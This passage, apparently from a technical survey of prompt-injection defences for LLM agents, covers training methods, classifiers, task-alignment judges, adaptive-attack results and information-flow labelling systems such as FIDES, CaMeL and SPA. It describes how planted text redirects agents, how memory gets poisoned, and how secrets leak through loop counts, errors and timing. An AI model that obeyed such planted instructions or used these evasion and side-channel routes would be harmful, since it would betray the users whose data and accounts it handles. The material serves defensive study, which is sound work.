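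Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, changed the interface as well as the model. An application supplies its instruction and its data separately, and a front end joins them with reserved separator tokens after removing anything in the data that could imitate a separator. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data. If *x* is an input containing such an injection and *y*₊ is the answer to the legitimate instruction, training minimises

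−log *p*(*y*₊ | *x*),

which raises the probability of the legitimate answer. On Llama and Mistral models, every manually written attack then succeeded less than 2% of the time. Attacks that a computer optimised against the model did better. One type fell from 97% to 9% on Llama, but another only from 97% to 58%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, explain this weakness by what the training leaves out. StruQ's training rewards the right answer but never shows the model a wrong one. A language model has so many possible outputs that raising the probability of one does not reliably lower the probability of another. SecAlign therefore adds *y*₋, the answer to the injected instruction, and trains the model to prefer *y*₊ to it. In the usual form of this technique, direct preference optimisation, the loss is

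−log σ( β · [ log( *p*(*y*₊|*x*) / *p*₀(*y*₊|*x*) ) − log( *p*(*y*₋|*x*) / *p*₀(*y*₋|*x*) ) ] ),

where *p*₀ is the model before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from *p*₀. The loss falls when the legitimate answer gains probability relative to the injected one. Nobody has to rate the answers, because the researchers know which is which from the way they built the example.

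SecAlign's training examples used only two simple kinds of attack, yet it reduced the success rate of manual attacks to 0% and of most optimised attacks to below 10% on five models. It was much less effective against attackers who adapted to it. Narisetty and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which adaptive attacks had success rates of about 100% against StruQ and 88% against SecAlign on one benchmark, and 46% against SecAlign on another.

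*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models to rank sources by five levels of privilege and penalises more serious violations more heavily. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that model providers now deliberately train this ranking into their models, which makes labelling sources correctly a security requirement. If a harness puts a stranger's text in a privileged role, a well-trained model gives that text more influence. Better training would therefore have increased the harm in the ChatGPT case where an app's text reached the model in the user role.

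### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate, usually small model that developers fine-tune on harmless prompts and known attacks. It scores a passage, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the harness withholds the passage or stops the task. Developers can add a classifier to almost any agent because the agent's own model needs no changes.

Content checks are difficult mainly because an attack need not look unusual. Hines and colleagues give the example of a plain request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account. Many legitimate documents also contain instructions meant for their human readers.

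When injections are rare, most of a classifier's alarms can be false. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an injection, and a classifier flags 95% of those pages and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 pages, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 1,998, so more than 95% of its alarms are false. An agent that reads 20 harmless pages for one task would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Raising the classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

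Some detectors measure a text's effect on a model instead of classifying the text directly. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the passage being checked, and flags the passage if the model fails to repeat the word. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent repeats a tool call from the first run, the tool results probably prompted that call, not the user's request.

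Another type of guard compares wording. DonkeyRail, the classifier that Xiao tested, computes three standard measures of overlap between the agent's reply and each of ten retrieved records. It then takes the highest value of each measure and combines the three values into a score.

Its false alarms depended almost entirely on the type of task. With gpt-6-luna as the agent, it flagged 37 of 48 quotations and 31 of 48 reused templates, but only two of 48 paraphrases and none of 48 ordinary acknowledgements. With gpt-6.1-sol, it flagged every quotation and every reused template. If the harness had blocked the flagged replies, gpt-6.1-sol would have completed 93 of its 192 legitimate tasks instead of 188. Blocking would have prevented nothing in the attack runs, because that model passed on no working instructions there. However, half of Xiao's legitimate tasks involved copying text, and a mailbox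 with fewer such tasks would produce fewer false alarms.

Xiao also tried a stricter threshold. It flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies per model that he used to set it, but after the request templates and record format changed, it flagged 69 of gpt-6.1-sol's 192 legitimate replies.

DonkeyRail had nevertheless scored almost perfectly on its original test set, with an AUC of 0.998. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. But the positive cases in that test were replies containing a fixed phrase, whether or not the instruction still worked. When Xiao compared replies that did pass on a working instruction with legitimate replies, the AUC was 0.64.

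He also proves that even a perfect AUC on a substitute label guarantees nothing about the real target. Let scores be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the substitute label be positive whenever the score is above ½, so that the AUC for this label is 1. Now let the true outcome match the label with probability *a*, regardless of the score. A truly positive case then comes from the upper half with probability *a*, and a truly negative one comes from the lower half with probability *a*. The AUC for the true outcome is

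*a*² + ½ · 2*a*(1 − *a*) = *a*.

The first term covers pairs with the positive case in the upper half and the negative case in the lower half. The second covers pairs in the same half, which are in the right order 50% of the time. Since *a* can be anything from 0 to 1, a developer has to measure whether the attack worked rather than infer it from a label that is easier to collect.

### Comparing an action with the task

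A language model can also judge whether an action serves the user's request, which avoids having to decide whether a text looks malicious. Task Shield, by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, is an early system of this kind. In the example with Ruth, it would work as follows:

1. A language model extracts two tasks from the user's message, to summarise the page and to mail the summary to Ruth.
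2. When the page arrives, the model extracts any instructions it contains and scores how much each one contributes to each of the user's tasks, from 0 to 1.
3. The planted instruction should score 0 on both tasks. Task Shield then adds a warning to the page's text, along with a reminder of what the user asked for.
4. If the agent still proposes to mail the attacker, Task Shield scores that call too. If the total is 0, it blocks the call and asks the agent to reconsider.

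For an instruction *e* and the set *T* of user tasks, the total is

C(*e*) = Σ (*t* in *T*) c(*e*, *t*).

Jia and colleagues flag an instruction only if this sum is 0. This lenient rule is meant to let the agent take intermediate steps, such as looking up an address. In their example, an agent should write to Alice but proposes a mail to Bob, which they count as misaligned. But the redirected mail in the example with Ruth contains the summary she was supposed to get, and if the scoring model gave it even 0.1 for that, the mail would go out.

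They tested Task Shield on AgentDojo with one run per task, using the same model as agent and judge. The results for GPT-4o under the strongest of three fixed attacks were as follows (all figures in per cent):

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Delimiters around tool results | 72.2 | 55.6 | 41.7 |
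| Repeating the user's request | 84.5 | 67.3 | 27.8 |
| Injection classifier | 41.2 | 21.1 | 8.0 |
| Choosing tools in advance | 72.2 | 56.3 | 6.8 |
| Task Shield | 73.2 | 69.8 | 2.1 |

The classifier stopped most of the attacks but also much of the legitimate work. Task Shield stopped more attacks and less legitimate work, probably because its judge was given the user's request and the classifier was not. Task Shield reduced attack success from 27.2% to 2.2% with GPT-4o mini. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could target the judge, but they did not test this.

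One of their own examples is the to-do list that causes trouble for the instruction hierarchy. They want the agent to accept the items on the list because the user has delegated them, and a contribution score allows this. The score would also allow an item that a stranger added, since carrying it out helps to complete the list too. The judge would need information about who wrote each item.

### Judges and rules about data

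Some rules depend on how an agent derived a result, which the text of the result may not show. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested language models on one such rule in 2026. An agent entered business expenses from a table of receipts, and US tax law lets businesses deduct only 50% of the cost of meals. Two frontier models, GPT 5.5 and a version of Claude Opus, received a description of the rule, the database query and its results, and had to decide whether the query broke the rule.

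Each model judged ten queries, five of which broke the rule, at each of several reasoning settings. The best accuracy was 50%, which GPT 5.5 reached by rejecting every query. Rejecting everything is useless in practice, where most queries are legitimate. Each judgement also took seconds.

This small test covers a single rule, and DAPLab published it to introduce its own tool for enforcing such rules in the database. With ten queries, a score of 50% is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The judge rejected every query, which is a clearer failure than its score because it means the verdict did not depend on the data at all. The task also suited a judge poorly, because checking the percentage is simple arithmetic once the database records which expense came from which receipt. DAPLab's tool still lets a rule call a language model when a check depends on meaning, such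 as whether a receipt's description sounds like a meal.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most of these results come from attacks that predate the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used automated searches, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, optimisation with the target's gradients, and a competition with over 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed.

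| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| Prompt wording | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request | above 95% |
| Prompt wording | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 96% and 98%, with two methods |
| Training | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training | Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
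| Classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for each |
| Classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often. On AgentDojo's standard injections, the attack success rate was as low as 1% against the two prompt-based defences, and Meta SecAlign had reported 2%. Nasr and colleagues also found that combining several classifiers did not stop their attacks. They compared the automated search with human participants on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

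The twelve figures do not rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's original benchmark where they could. They also gave the attacker a great deal of computing power and, in the automated attacks on classifiers, the score after each attempt. Someone who writes a web page to attack a stranger's agent gets much less feedback. But the human participants succeeded with limited feedback, and the attack that succeeded 76% of the time against MELON used no knowledge of the defence. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a low success rate for fixed attacks does not show that a defence is secure, and weaker evidence about how often real attacks succeed. Task Shield was not among the twelve defences tested.

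### Figures for current models

Developers now combine training with classifiers and other safeguards, and publish attack success rates in their models' system cards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

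TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from an August 2026 update of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card. An automated attacker trained by OpenAI succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts when it wrote as the user. When the attack arrived in material returned by a tool, the average success rate was 3.77% for the Sol version and 2.94% for the Luna version. OpenAI has since released a newer model, covered in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

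These rates are far below those for the models of 2024. They don't show which company's model is safer, because OpenAI counted individual attempts in its own environments and Gray Swan counted successes after 15 attempts in different ones. The result for Opus 5 in the browser is impressive, but it is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2%, even if the 129 scenarios were independent. Narisetty and colleagues report that OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

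Older figures from Anthropic show that an attack success rate measured in one setting can badly understate the risk in another. According to VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.6 system card, the success rate was 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards.

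The number of attempts matters as well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been

1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

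The real figures are lower, and the gap is much wider at a hundred attempts. This would be expected if some targets were easy to attack and others resisted nearly everything. A defender should therefore worry more about an attacker who can choose among many targets than about one who keeps trying the same target. Even so, the rate at a hundred attempts was more than 13 times the rate at one, so a system card that gives only the single-attempt rate provides little information about the risk from a persistent attacker.

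### The case for content checks

Added safeguards can lower the success rate of attacks even when the attacker adapts. In Anthropic's browser tests, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% when its improved safeguards, which include classifiers, were added. For Sonnet 4.5 the rate fell from 13.8% to 1.9%. Anthropic was testing its own products, but these results should be weighed against those of Nasr and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend detectors as a limited part of a broader defence, because detectors block unsophisticated attacks. Blocking these is useful because most attackers will not spend days optimising a web page against one particular agent.

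Content checks are also easy to install. A developer can add datamarking with a text replacement and a few sentences in the system prompt. A classifier or a judge needs only the text that already passes through the harness. None of these checks requires the tools to label their results or the model's software to carry those labels forward.

Their other advantage is that they can take meaning into account. If the planted page leads the agent to pick the wrong Ruth from the address book, a simple check on the recipient's origin would allow the call. A judge could detect that this Ruth works for another company and has nothing to do with the project, but it would need the user's request and both address-book entries to do so reliably.

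## Tracking where information in the agent's context came from

An LLM judge may spot the wrong Ruth, but it has to read text that an attacker may have written for it. Taint tracking avoids this risk by ignoring the content of the text. The harness labels each piece of information by its source, carries the labels forward as the agent works, and checks them against a written policy before each tool call. However, anything a language model reads can influence anything it writes, so a harness that applies the labels strictly soon has to treat all of the agent's output as untrusted. Most designs since 2023 try to limit that effect.

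### One label for the whole context

At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set the method out as an algorithm. Each label combines an integrity part (trusted or untrusted) with a confidentiality part (public or secret), both ordered as in Denning's model. The join works on each part separately, so (trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret). The harness then follows five rules:

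1. It labels the system prompt and the user's request (trusted, public), and labels stored or outside data by source.
2. It keeps one label for the whole context. When a message with label ℓ arrives, the new context label is the old one joined with ℓ.
3. It gives everything the model writes the label of the context, because it cannot trace which parts of the context influenced the output.
4. Before running a tool call, it compares the labels of the call and its arguments with the tool's policy, and refuses the call if they do not comply.
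5. It labels the tool's result with the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. One lets a consequential call, such as a payment, run only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The other lets a call send data out only if every recipient may read that data. For the second policy, they label each text with the set of people who may read it, instead of as public or secret. A text made from two others gets the intersection of their sets. If Ann, Ben and Ruth may read one file and Ben, Ruth and Tom may read another, only Ben and Ruth may read a text made from both. The second policy limits what a call can disclose, but it does not prevent injections, since planted text can still trigger a call.

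In the running example, suppose the user's address book is trusted and secret. The labels develop as follows:

| Step | Label of the new text | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The harness passes on the user's request | (trusted, public) | (trusted, public) |
| The model calls the page-reading tool | (trusted, public) | (trusted, public) |
| The harness appends the page | (untrusted, public) | (untrusted, public) |
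| The model looks up "Ruth" | (untrusted, public) | (untrusted, public) |
| The harness appends Ruth's address | (untrusted, secret) | (untrusted, secret) |
| The model calls the mail tool | (untrusted, secret) | The harness refuses the call |

Ruth's address comes from a trusted address book, but the harness labels it untrusted because the model wrote the query after reading the page. The context label therefore also catches the attack in which planted text makes the model look up a different Ruth.

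### After one untrusted read

The harness would refuse to send the mail even if the page were harmless, as it would under Biba's rules. Looking up Ruth's address before reading the page doesn't help. The address would then be trusted, but the model would still write the mail call after reading the page, when everything it writes is untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested label checks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When there was no attack, adding the checks to an ordinary agent reduced the share of tasks it completed from 93.3% to 20.0% in the Slack environment and from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking.

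One response is to stop treating the model's output as dependent on everything in its context. Costa and colleagues describe permissive label propagation, a method by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) that finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone. In the example, the decision to look up Ruth depends only on the user's request. If the model produces the same lookup without the page in its context, the harness can label the lookup trusted. Costa and colleagues report that the regenerated response is about as useful as the original. They also mention RTBAS, a later system that uses either the model's attention weights or a language model's judgment to decide which messages mattered.

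Regenerating the output from a subset of the messages justifies the more permissive label, since the model never reads the omitted messages. However, choosing the subset requires examining the whole context, so untrusted text might still affect the choice. Lowering a label because a judge finds a message irrelevant is harder to justify, since an attacker can write text to mislead the judge. Neither approach helps with the email if one model writes the whole call, because the call includes the summary, which has to depend on the page.

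### A planner that does not read untrusted text

The alternative is to separate the decision to send the mail from the writing of the summary. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores untrusted text under variable names and gives the privileged model only the names. With labels added, the mail to Ruth goes like this:

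1. The privileged model asks for the page. The controller stores the text as PAGE, which is (untrusted, public). The privileged model's context remains (trusted, public).
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of PAGE. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as SUMMARY, also (untrusted, public). The context label does not change.
3. The privileged model looks up Ruth and receives her address. Its context becomes (trusted, secret).
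4. It calls the mail tool with Ruth's address as the recipient and SUMMARY as the body. The controller replaces the name with the text and sends the mail.

A policy that requires a trusted call and recipient but accepts an untrusted body allows this. The planted passage can make the quarantined model write a bad summary, but it cannot make the privileged model do anything, because the privileged model never reads it.

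The controller may pass an answer from the quarantined model to the privileged one only if it can verify that the answer belongs to a fixed set of categories, because any other answer could contain another injection.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants more complex and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that let untrusted text through would undo the protection. The user also reads the quarantined model's output, which could persuade her to paste private data into an attacker's website.

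### FIDES

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, combines variables with labels. Its planner, the component that chooses the next action, shows the model any tool result that would not raise the context label and hides the rest in variables. It can do this field by field, so for a list of emails the model might receive the senders and dates but only variable names for the subjects and bodies. When the model uses a variable in a call, the planner inserts the value, which keeps its own label, so a trusted call can have an untrusted argument.

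The model has two ways to learn about a hidden value. It can open the variable, which puts the text in its context and raises the context label. It can also send the variable to a quarantined model with a question, and the answer becomes a new variable. If the question demands a certain type of answer, FIDES adds the type to the label, in order of how much information it can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

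Suppose a user asks her agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner's model queries the quarantined model for a yes/no answer on whether there is a request and reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A policy can let the yes/no answer influence the next step, even though it comes from an untrusted email, because it carries at most one bit of information.

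This is a deliberate exception to the labels. An attacker can still make the answer yes, so the exception's safety depends on what the bit controls. A choice among *k* options carries up to log₂ *k* bits, and these add up over repeated questions, so a policy that permits many small answers can give an attacker a good deal of influence. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them.

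How much a planner can do without opening variables depends on the task. A task is data-independent if a single sequence of actions would complete it whatever the stored data is. Mailing Ruth a summary of a page is data-independent because the steps are the same whatever the page contains, while working through a to-do list is data-dependent because the steps depend on the items listed. Costa and colleagues classify 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks as data-dependent, compared with 10% of travel tasks and 5% of workspace tasks.

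In tests, a fixed attack written with knowledge of the agent's tools succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without policy checks, and never against FIDES with them. Hiding text in variables was not enough on its own, because the model could open a variable, read the injection and follow it.

The zero is a corrected figure. AgentDojo's grader counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, and Costa and colleagues reclassified them by hand. They say such discrepancies arise because the grader counted calls that the policy had blocked, because the policy allowed the action, or because the attack changed only some text without altering what the agent did. The last category might still matter to Ruth, who could receive a false summary. Costa and colleagues also labelled a field untrusted whenever any AgentDojo attack used it. The result is therefore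 good evidence that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but it does not test whether someone would label a real mailbox correctly.

The share of tasks completed without an attack was as follows (GPT-4o, in per cent):

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
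| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policy already allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context and the variables only hindered the agent. Some failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, but the agent may not schedule a payment after opening it. Other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. With o1, a reasoning model from the same year, FIDES's average advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

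### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues show that their algorithm can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, which agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets. Suppose the agent makes a certain sequence of calls on *d*₁, and let *g* be the combined effect of those calls on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*₁ and *d*₂ agree on all public data, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) do too.

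A fixed series of calls never copies a secret into a public place. The argument assumes that the model is a deterministic function and that the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the labels are correct.

Explicit secrecy holds the sequence of calls fixed, but a secret may determine which calls the agent makes. Suppose the user's calendar is secret, and the agent visits a railway's website only if the user has a trip the next day. If the policy allows page visits without a check, the visit goes ahead even though the railway can infer the trip from its server log. The visit contains no calendar data, so this is an implicit flow, which explicit secrecy does not exclude.

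Non-interference is a stronger property that prevents secrets from affecting public outputs at all. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive, because once the agent has used a tool that may read secrets, it would essentially forbid any tool that can write to a public place. Accepting a weaker guarantee is also common in older software, including TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones. This compromise seems reasonable for prompt injection, where the worst attacks copy whole documents or misdirect payments, but it is less reassuring when the secret is a single yes or no.

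### Counting interruptions

The loss in completed tasks may make label checks look worse than they are. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that many products already ask the user to approve consequential actions. GitHub Copilot's chat, for instance, runs read-only tools without asking but asks before it uses others. The usual comparison doesn't allow the protected agent to ask for approval and doesn't require the unprotected one to. If both could ask, an agent with labels would need approval only for calls that fail the policy.

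Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures for this. For each task *i*, let *v*ᵢ be the number of calls that need approval. Then

human load = the sum of *v*ᵢ over all completed tasks,

TCR@*k* = the share of all tasks completed with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without any help, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited approvals.

Prudentia extends FIDES by planning around the policy. It shows the model which calls the policy restricts and what label the context currently has. Before opening a variable, the model has to write down why that is necessary and which calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a text, which relabels the text as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items that each need a consequential call, one endorsement replaces ten approvals.

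The results on AgentDojo, again without attacks, depend on the model:

| Model | Agent | TCR@0 (%) | TCR@∞ (%) | Human load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 35.1 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary, with labels | 43.4 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7 | 80.0 | 7.3 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 53.2 | 75.7 | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 59.4 | 73.2 | 19.2 |
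| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3 | 56.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 42.5 | 61.4 | 23.8 |

With GPT-5, combining labels with policy-aware planning doubles the share of tasks that need no human. GPT-4o does worse on that measure with Prudentia than with FIDES, so Prudentia needs a model that can plan around restrictions. The human load leaves out failed tasks, so it should be read together with the completion rate.

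On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, no attack succeeded against Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. The users' tasks were to upvote or comment on a post, so the agent never had to open anything a stranger had written.

Both measures assume that the user approves legitimate requests, and the security claim assumes that she rejects malicious ones. Willison expected users to learn to click "OK" on everything. If he is right, making fewer requests helps because each one gets more attention. But an endorsement covers more than the approval of a single call. A user who carelessly endorses a to-do list releases every item on it, including any that a stranger added.

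Planning also costs more. Kolluri and colleagues roughly estimate that a banking task with GPT-4o cost 0.4 US cents with an ordinary labelled agent, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. They had not tried to reduce these costs.

### Fixing the plan in advance

In another group of designs, the agent writes its whole plan before it reads anything untrusted. The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it addresses a flaw in his own pattern. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, so it has to ask the quarantined model for the address. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the document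 then goes to the attacker even though every step of the plan is what the user intended.

In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values derive from which others. It tags each value with capabilities, which record the value's sources and permitted readers. (These are different from the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder call capabilities.) The address from the notes therefore has a tag recording its origin, and the mail tool's policy can allow the message if the user trusts the address and require her approval otherwise.

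Kolluri and colleagues describe CaMeL's plan as unable to depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES planner may open a variable and accept a higher context label. CaMeL's policies are ordinary code written for each tool, so they can express conditions that a comparison of labels cannot, but the protection depends on every policy being correct. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks, and they attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted input as equally risky.

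Willison notes that this design can also improve privacy. The quarantined model has the easier task, so it can be a small model running on the user's own machine, and the company that runs the privileged model never receives the user's documents.

### Agents that remember

All these designs protect a single request, but many agents keep results for later use. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks her agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday she asks the agent to pay the invoice. By then the number is in the agent's memory, and without a label it looks no different from anything else stored there.

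SPA calls its planning model once per request to write a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, and loop. A checker computes the label of every step before any of them runs and rejects the plan if any step breaks the policy. SPA does not let the planning model revise a rejected plan, because the checker's feedback could guide it towards a harmful plan that passes.

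SPA stores each result's value and label, along with the planning model's description of what the result represents and which request produced it. On Tuesday, the model reads only the description. It can plan to retrieve the invoice, and the value returns with Monday's label. If the payment tool requires trusted input, the checker rejects the plan, whether or not the invoice is genuine.

Unlike FIDES, SPA also tracks implicit flows within a plan. The checker keeps an extra label, called pc (for "program counter"), for the circumstances under which a step runs. For a step with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

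label(step) = pc ⊔ label(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*x*ₙ),

and inside a branch that depends on a test *t*,

new pc = old pc ⊔ label(*t*).

The agent might have to mail Ruth a fixed sentence if a web page reports that an event has been cancelled. The user supplied both the sentence and the recipient, but the call is untrusted because the page determines whether the mail is sent. The checker applies the new pc to both branches, since it cannot determine in advance which one will run. It also handles the railway example if the policy for the website tool accepts only public input. The visit to the website counts as secret because it depends on the calendar, so the checker rejects the plan whether or not there is a trip.

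Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their own version, which splits each user task into two to five requests. The figures are percentages, and utility is for runs without attacks:

| Configuration | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo-MQ: utility | AgentDojo-MQ: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, no label checks | 53.0 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 0.3 |
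| Fixed plan, label checks | 29.0 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 0.2 |
| Fixed plan, no label checks, stored values shown to the planning model | – | – | 65.9 | 0.6 |

On AgentDojo, almost all of the protection comes from fixing the plan. The label checks stopped the four attacks out of 949 that still succeeded with a fixed plan, and they reduced utility by 24 percentage points. In the test with several requests, AgentDojo's grader counted two of the remaining attacks as successful even though the checker had rejected the plan.

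The labels may be more useful than this result suggests, because the test's attacks are mostly planted instructions, which a fixed plan already ignores. The account number in the invoice is a false value rather than an instruction, so a fixed plan would pass it to the payment tool. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attacks only weakly test delayed poisoning of an agent's memory. Their results are better evidence of how much the labels disrupt the agent's work. About 53% of single-request runs stopped at the label check, typically because the plan passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required trusted input. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields, setting separate requirements for each argument, or endorsing a value after an explicit check.

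Hiding the stored values only slightly reduced how often plans retrieved what they needed from memory. When a later request needed a result that an earlier one had stored, its plan retrieved the result 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them.

SPA has a stricter mode that also hides the installed tools' descriptions, in case an attacker wrote one of them. The model invents the tools it needs from the user's request, and another stage matches them to real ones. The matching failed in about three quarters of runs, so this mode is not yet practical.

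### Loops, errors and timing

Some leaks occur even when no tool call contains a secret and every call is allowed. Security engineers call them side channels. Tallam and Miller describe three for CaMeL:

- **Loop counts.** If a program fetches a public page as many times as a secret number indicates, the page's owner can read the number from the access log.
- **Errors.** If a step fails only when a secret meets some condition, the presence or absence of the error reveals one bit per run.
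- **Timing.** If a step takes longer for some secret values than for others, anyone who can time the agent learns something about the value.

An attacker who learns only one bit per run can still recover a secret if they can choose the condition and repeat the attempt. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3, so 14 well-chosen yes/no observations would identify it. The attacker must also be able to observe the agent, which someone who only plants text in a web page may not be able to do.

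Labels can prevent some indirect leaks of secret information. SPA applies the pc label to the body of a loop, so it can reject a public action whose number of repetitions depends on a secret. SPA does not clearly prevent leaks through errors, because its interpreter ends the whole request at the first failed step. If a secret value causes a failure, later public actions don't run, and an observer could notice that they are missing. FIDES's formal model leaves out timing and the size of network packets.

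Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, suggest limiting loops whose length depends on a secret, returning errors as ordinary values, and making each sensitive step take as long as its slowest case. They report no tests of these measures against side channels. The last measure comes from cryptography, where operations take microseconds. A call to a language model can take from a second to several minutes, so the agent would have to wait as long as the slowest call every time.

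## Checking each argument against its origin

A check that gives one verdict on the whole mail to Ruth cannot accept the web page as the source of the body while rejecting it as the source of the recipient. If it blocks every mail that depends on the page, the summary never goes out, and if it allows such mails, an attacker can change the recipient. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) therefore proposes PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), a monitor that checks each argument separately. PACT accepts untrusted text in arguments that only carry content but is strict about authority-bearing arguments, such as recipients, file paths and shell commands.

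### Roles, trust levels and tags

PACT needs a contract for each tool. The contract gives every argument one of six roles, and each role has a default trust requirement:

| Role | Typical arguments | Trust required by default |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipients, web addresses, file paths, accounts | USER or higher |
| Command | Shell commands, queries that change data | USER or TRUSTED, depending on the tool |
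| Credential | Passwords, tokens, API keys | TRUSTED |
| Content | Message bodies, summaries, reports | EXTERNAL is enough |
| Selector | Identifiers, filters, search handles | Set for each tool |
| Control | Flags such as "overwrite" | A conservative default |

An argument's name does not settle its role. A "query" is content in a web search but a command if it changes a database.

The four levels of trust have a fixed order:

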